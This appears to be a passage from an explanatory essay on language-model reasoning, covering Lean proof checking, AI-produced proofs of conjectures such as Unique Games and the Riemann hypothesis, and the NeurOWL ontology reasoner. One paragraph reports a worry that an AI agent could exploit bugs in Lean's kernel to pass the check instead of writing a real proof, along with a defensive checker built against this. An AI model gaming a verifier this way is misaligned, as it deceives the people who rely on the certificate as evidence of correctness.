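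One experiment varied how many words always played the same role in training. If "lamp" only appears as A, for example, a line that ends in "lamp" must be ABA, and the network can identify the pattern without comparing words. When every word could play either role, the intervention worked 98% of the time. When every word was tied to one role, it almost never worked, yet the networks' accuracy on new problems of the same kind was close to perfect.

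The change didn't show up in accuracy, but it did when the researchers reversed the roles, so that words seen only as A now appeared as B. Networks trained on fully biased data failed this test when the vocabulary was 100 words but passed when it was much larger, so biased data doesn't always stop a network from learning the rule.

Networks were generally more likely to develop roles when their training data were more varied. With 100 words, the intervention worked 5% of the time with two patterns and 95% with ten, measured when the network first became accurate. Some networks with small vocabularies also switched from a shortcut to roles after much more training. The network's design mattered little, since even a simple network without attention developed roles when its data were varied enough. But none of these networks developed the second and third groups of heads found in Llama, so similar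 behavior can come from different mechanisms.

Real text has the same kind of bias for familiar classes. "Sparrow" is often a subclass and hardly ever a superclass, while "animal" is usually a superclass. A model could do well on ordinary questions just by learning which side of "is a" each word tends to go on. To test for this, researchers could give it the premises "every animal is a sparrow" and "every sparrow is a rock", ask whether every animal is a rock, and edit the subclass and superclass roles inside the model to see whether its answer changes accordingly.

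## Machine-checked proofs and external reasoners

The tasks that researchers have traced inside networks take only a few steps, while a mathematical proof can take thousands. In 2026, language models proved some of the most famous open conjectures, often in a form that a computer program can check.

### What a proof checker does

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. The results in this section rely on Lean, a program that does this checking.

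Suppose h₁ is the premise that every wug is a dax, and h₂ the premise that every dax is a fep. In Lean, a proof that every wug is a fep can be this short:

`fun x h => h₂ x (h₁ x h)`

Here x is any object and h is a proof that x is a wug. Applying h₁ gives a proof that x is a dax, and applying h₂ to that gives a proof that x is a fep. If you swap h₁ and h₂, Lean rejects the line, because h₂ needs a proof that x is a dax and h only shows that x is a wug. Lean checks only form, so it treats wugs and prime numbers the same way and rejects an argument with a gap, however fluently it is written.

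Lean's reliability depends on its kernel, a small program that checks every proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models got very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but wrote con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof of its own reliability.

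A more ordinary danger is that the code proves something other than the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the blog Xena that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise. A Lean check is therefore little evidence for a paper's claim until someone has compared the claim with the formal statement.

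### Open problems and recall

If nobody had proved a theorem before, the training text contained no proof of it, so the model can't have recalled one. Checking the proof by machine then rules out the other simple explanation, that the text merely looks like a proof.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved, however. In late 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had found solutions that already existed in the literature. A published solution to a minor problem that few people follow could plausibly go unnoticed, but not a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists have worked on for over 150 years.

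A new proof can still be full of remembered parts, since models, like mathematicians, have read the lemmas and techniques of every field they work in. But a model can't have remembered how a new proof arranges those parts, so the surface-form hypothesis predicts that models will have trouble arranging them.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is that, for large enough p, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy 1% of a system of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b (mod p), even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. (No polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem unless P = NP.) In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that the proof came from OpenAI's latest internal model rather than a system built for the purpose. The same model proved L = BPL, the result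 about random choices and logarithmic memory. The Unique Games proof and some, but not all, of the other results come with Lean certificates.

People did their main work on the Unique Games proof afterwards. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant. But she found that it introduced a completely new code (a way of encoding information with redundancy), which she called "some alien craziness". By the end of the month she was lecturing on the proof, having studied it closely with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture.

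Here the logic was correct even though the prose was bad, the opposite of the failure that critics of language models usually describe. This is hard to explain if a model's logic is a by-product of imitating how proofs sound.

Later in October, as Fortnow reported, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Aaronson describes OpenAI's algorithm as taking roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, which grows more slowly than any exponential in n.

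Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. It reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result has a Lean formalization.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider checked the formal statement of OpenAI's version and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. He also calculated that the version of the algorithm with the best bound tries every possibility until the input reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. This makes the algorithm useless in practice but better evidence of reasoning. No one could have discovered that it works by running it on examples, because it tries every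 possibility on any example that fits in a computer, so the model had to reach the result by argument.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which implies the tightest possible control over how many primes there are up to a given size, followed on November 20. The mathematician Levent Alpöge wrote it with Claude and released it as a Lean library of 17 million lines. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. He had the idea of combining two approaches that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem, after which, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

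One of Claude's contributions concerned an older argument by Stepanov, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. That argument depends on counting how many times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested replacing this count with a chain of operations known as theta lifts, using √X lifts for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected that detail alone to astonish other mathematicians.

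The checking was unusually thorough. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
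- The proof is valid according to Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, including con-leche.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof doesn't depend on a hidden assumption.

### Could the checker be doing the reasoning?

A skeptic can accept all these proofs and still deny that the model reasoned. Perhaps the model generates huge numbers of plausible candidates, nearly all of them wrong, and the rigor comes from Lean, which filters out all but the rare correct one.

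A short calculation rules out the simplest version of this objection. If a proof has 100 steps and a fluent guess at each step is right half the time, only one complete attempt in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, would succeed.

A better version has the system repair its attempts as it goes, since Lean reports where a proof fails. At two tries per step, the same proof would take about 200 tries. But Lean checks only whether a step is valid, not whether it helps complete the proof. Saparov and He distinguish these two problems, and the models of 2022 made valid steps but chose badly among them. A checker can make up for careless steps, but whatever proposes the steps has to choose useful ones.

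A proof written with Lean's help is strong evidence of planning but much weaker evidence that the model applies rules reliably by itself. The Riemann library, at 17 million lines, is an extreme case. A writer who got each line right 99.9999% of the time would have about a one in 24 million chance of getting every line right without correction, so the library must have depended heavily on feedback from the checker.

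How many attempts the systems made is partly on record, and the figures differ widely:

| Result | Recorded effort |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 problems tried and 10% solved, at about three hours of computing for each solution |
| Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm | 14 million tokens |
| Anthropic's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, August | 650 failed ideas, then about 60 subagents; 31 million tokens in all |
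| OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow, September | 10,000 agents |

Aaronson, the source for the first row, describes a single attempt at each problem. This makes it unlikely that the model sifted through thousands of finished proofs, although a model can try and drop many ideas in three hours. The last row, from Quanta Magazine, looks much more like a large-scale search. The agents in that row found that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", and Lean has checked the result.

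The August result is the best documented. An employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic reports that none of Claude's first 650 ideas worked. On the second try, the subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The system was generating ideas and checking them, but it did much of the checking itself.

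Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the transcript of the subagent that made the breakthrough. Another instance of Claude had told it to develop an idea for bounding the zeros off the critical line, which don't exist if the hypothesis is true. In three and a half hours, with 53 tool calls, none of them to the network, it established that the idea didn't work. It then succeeded by using the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested. Blind generation would give no reason to expect a failed approach to be turned into a related one. However, the transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning, so it doesn't fully show why the model changed its approach.

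Proofs that a model first writes in ordinary mathematical prose are a more direct test, because no checker guides each step. The August paper, which lists Claude (2026) as its author, takes this form and includes formal verification in an appendix. OpenAI's October release allows a rougher comparison across many results. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers, fewer than half of which have Lean code. If all the rigor came from Lean, the roughly 400 papers without it should contain many mistakes. By mid-November, three had been retracted because of a sign error.

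The true number of errors is probably higher, since five weeks is too short for specialists to read hundreds of difficult papers, and OpenAI may have screened out bad proofs by other means before the release. Still, experts in formal proof no longer treat informal proof as the models' weakness. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about many other aspects of the rush to formalize, but they write that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally.

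### Selected successes

Companies announce the problems their models solve. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after OpenAI published ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. Even the 10% success rate in October depends on which problems were on the list, so it can't be read as the chance that a model will solve a problem somebody else picks.

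This complaint applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that for three decades people had named it as the result to watch for, so nobody chose it afterwards because it turned out to be easy for AI.

Selection makes a success rate meaningless, but a single valid proof still shows that a system can produce one. The failures are weak evidence that the model lacks the rules of logic, because human experts had failed on the same problems.

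A proof cannot show how it was produced. A Lean file is equally valid whether a person, a language model or an exhaustive search wrote it. A network that tracked variables exactly could produce the same file as one that used approximate associations and corrected itself along the way. Distinguishing the two networks requires the kind of intervention that researchers have so far carried out on much smaller models and much simpler tasks.

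### Giving the deduction to a reasoner

In mathematics the model proposes an argument and the checker approves it. Some ontology systems divide the work differently and leave the deduction to a conventional reasoning program. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NeurOWL*, built one for ontologies with missing axioms, which in practice means most large ones. Their example has three axioms:

- PersianCat ⊑ PetCat
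- Cat ⊑ Mammal
- Mammal ⊑ Animal ⊓ ∃produces.Milk

The question is whether every pet cat is an animal. Obviously it is, but nobody wrote down that pet cats are cats, so the conclusion doesn't follow. NeurOWL proceeds like this:

1. The reasoner tries to derive PetCat ⊑ Animal. If it could, the system would return the proof and stop. It can't.
2. The reasoner lists the known subclasses of Animal, here Mammal and Cat. Each suggests a possible missing axiom, PetCat ⊑ Mammal or PetCat ⊑ Cat.
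3. The language model judges which of these are true. Suppose it accepts both.
4. The system drops PetCat ⊑ Mammal, which follows from the other. It returns PetCat ⊑ Cat as the missing axiom, together with the two existing axioms that lead from Cat to Animal.

If this fails, NeurOWL also searches upward from PetCat, and then for any class C that could link PetCat to Animal. A large ontology has far too many candidates for a language model to read, so the system ranks them by the average of two scores, one for PetCat ⊑ C and one for C ⊑ Animal. The scores come from a geometric model that extends He and colleagues' hyperbolic one. The language model answers the original question directly only if no link is found.

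The language model's task here is almost the reverse of what a logic test measures, because it depends on knowledge of what the class names mean, such as that pet cats are cats. Replacing the class names with "wug" and "dax" would not affect the reasoner, but it would leave the language model with no basis for relating the classes.

Yang and colleagues tested the system by deleting axioms from real ontologies, 5% of them in the main setting. They then asked about conclusions that could not be derived without the deleted axioms, along with an equal number of false conclusions, some about closely related classes. The best F-score was 0.970. The reasoner alone would score zero because none of the true conclusions follows from the remaining axioms, so every correct "yes" depends on the language model's knowledge.

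A language model asked directly can answer that pet cats are animals, but NeurOWL can also identify the gap in the ontology and prove that filling it is enough. NeurOWL's best score for finding the right missing axioms was 0.894.

It is less clear whether the extra machinery also makes the yes-or-no answers more accurate. Small questions such as "is a pet cat a cat?" may be easier than the original one, but each is another chance to make a mistake. If the original statement is false, every axiom that would complete a path to it is also false, and accepting just one gives the wrong answer. A model that wrongly accepts 1% of false axioms would accept at least one of ten independent false candidates about 10% of the time. Only a comparison with the same language model answering the same questions directly can separate these effects.

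### Deficit or division of labor

A language model that needs an external reasoner may still be able to reason, since people use such programs too. Hales had his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, checked by computer, which doesn't suggest that he couldn't do mathematics.

Saving computation can be reason enough to leave deduction to an external reasoner. A conventional reasoner can process every axiom in an ontology as large as SNOMED CT, while a language model would need a lot of computation to read them all and might overlook one. Covering every axiom matters most when a conclusion doesn't follow. A proof needs only a few axioms, but ruling out a proof requires taking all of them into account, because any one could supply the missing step.

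The reasoner guarantees that NeurOWL's explanation entails the conclusion, but not that the axiom the language model added is true. If the model had accepted "every pet cat is a reptile" in an ontology of reptiles, the reasoner would have derived its consequences in the same way.

A test of whether a language model has a deficit should use the reasoner only to grade the model's work. The earlier test of ontology proofs used ELK this way, and o4-mini failed on most of the hard relational proofs. A reasoner would have supplied reliability that o4-mini lacked. NeurOWL's design can't show whether the same is true of a newer model, because its language model never has to make a deduction.
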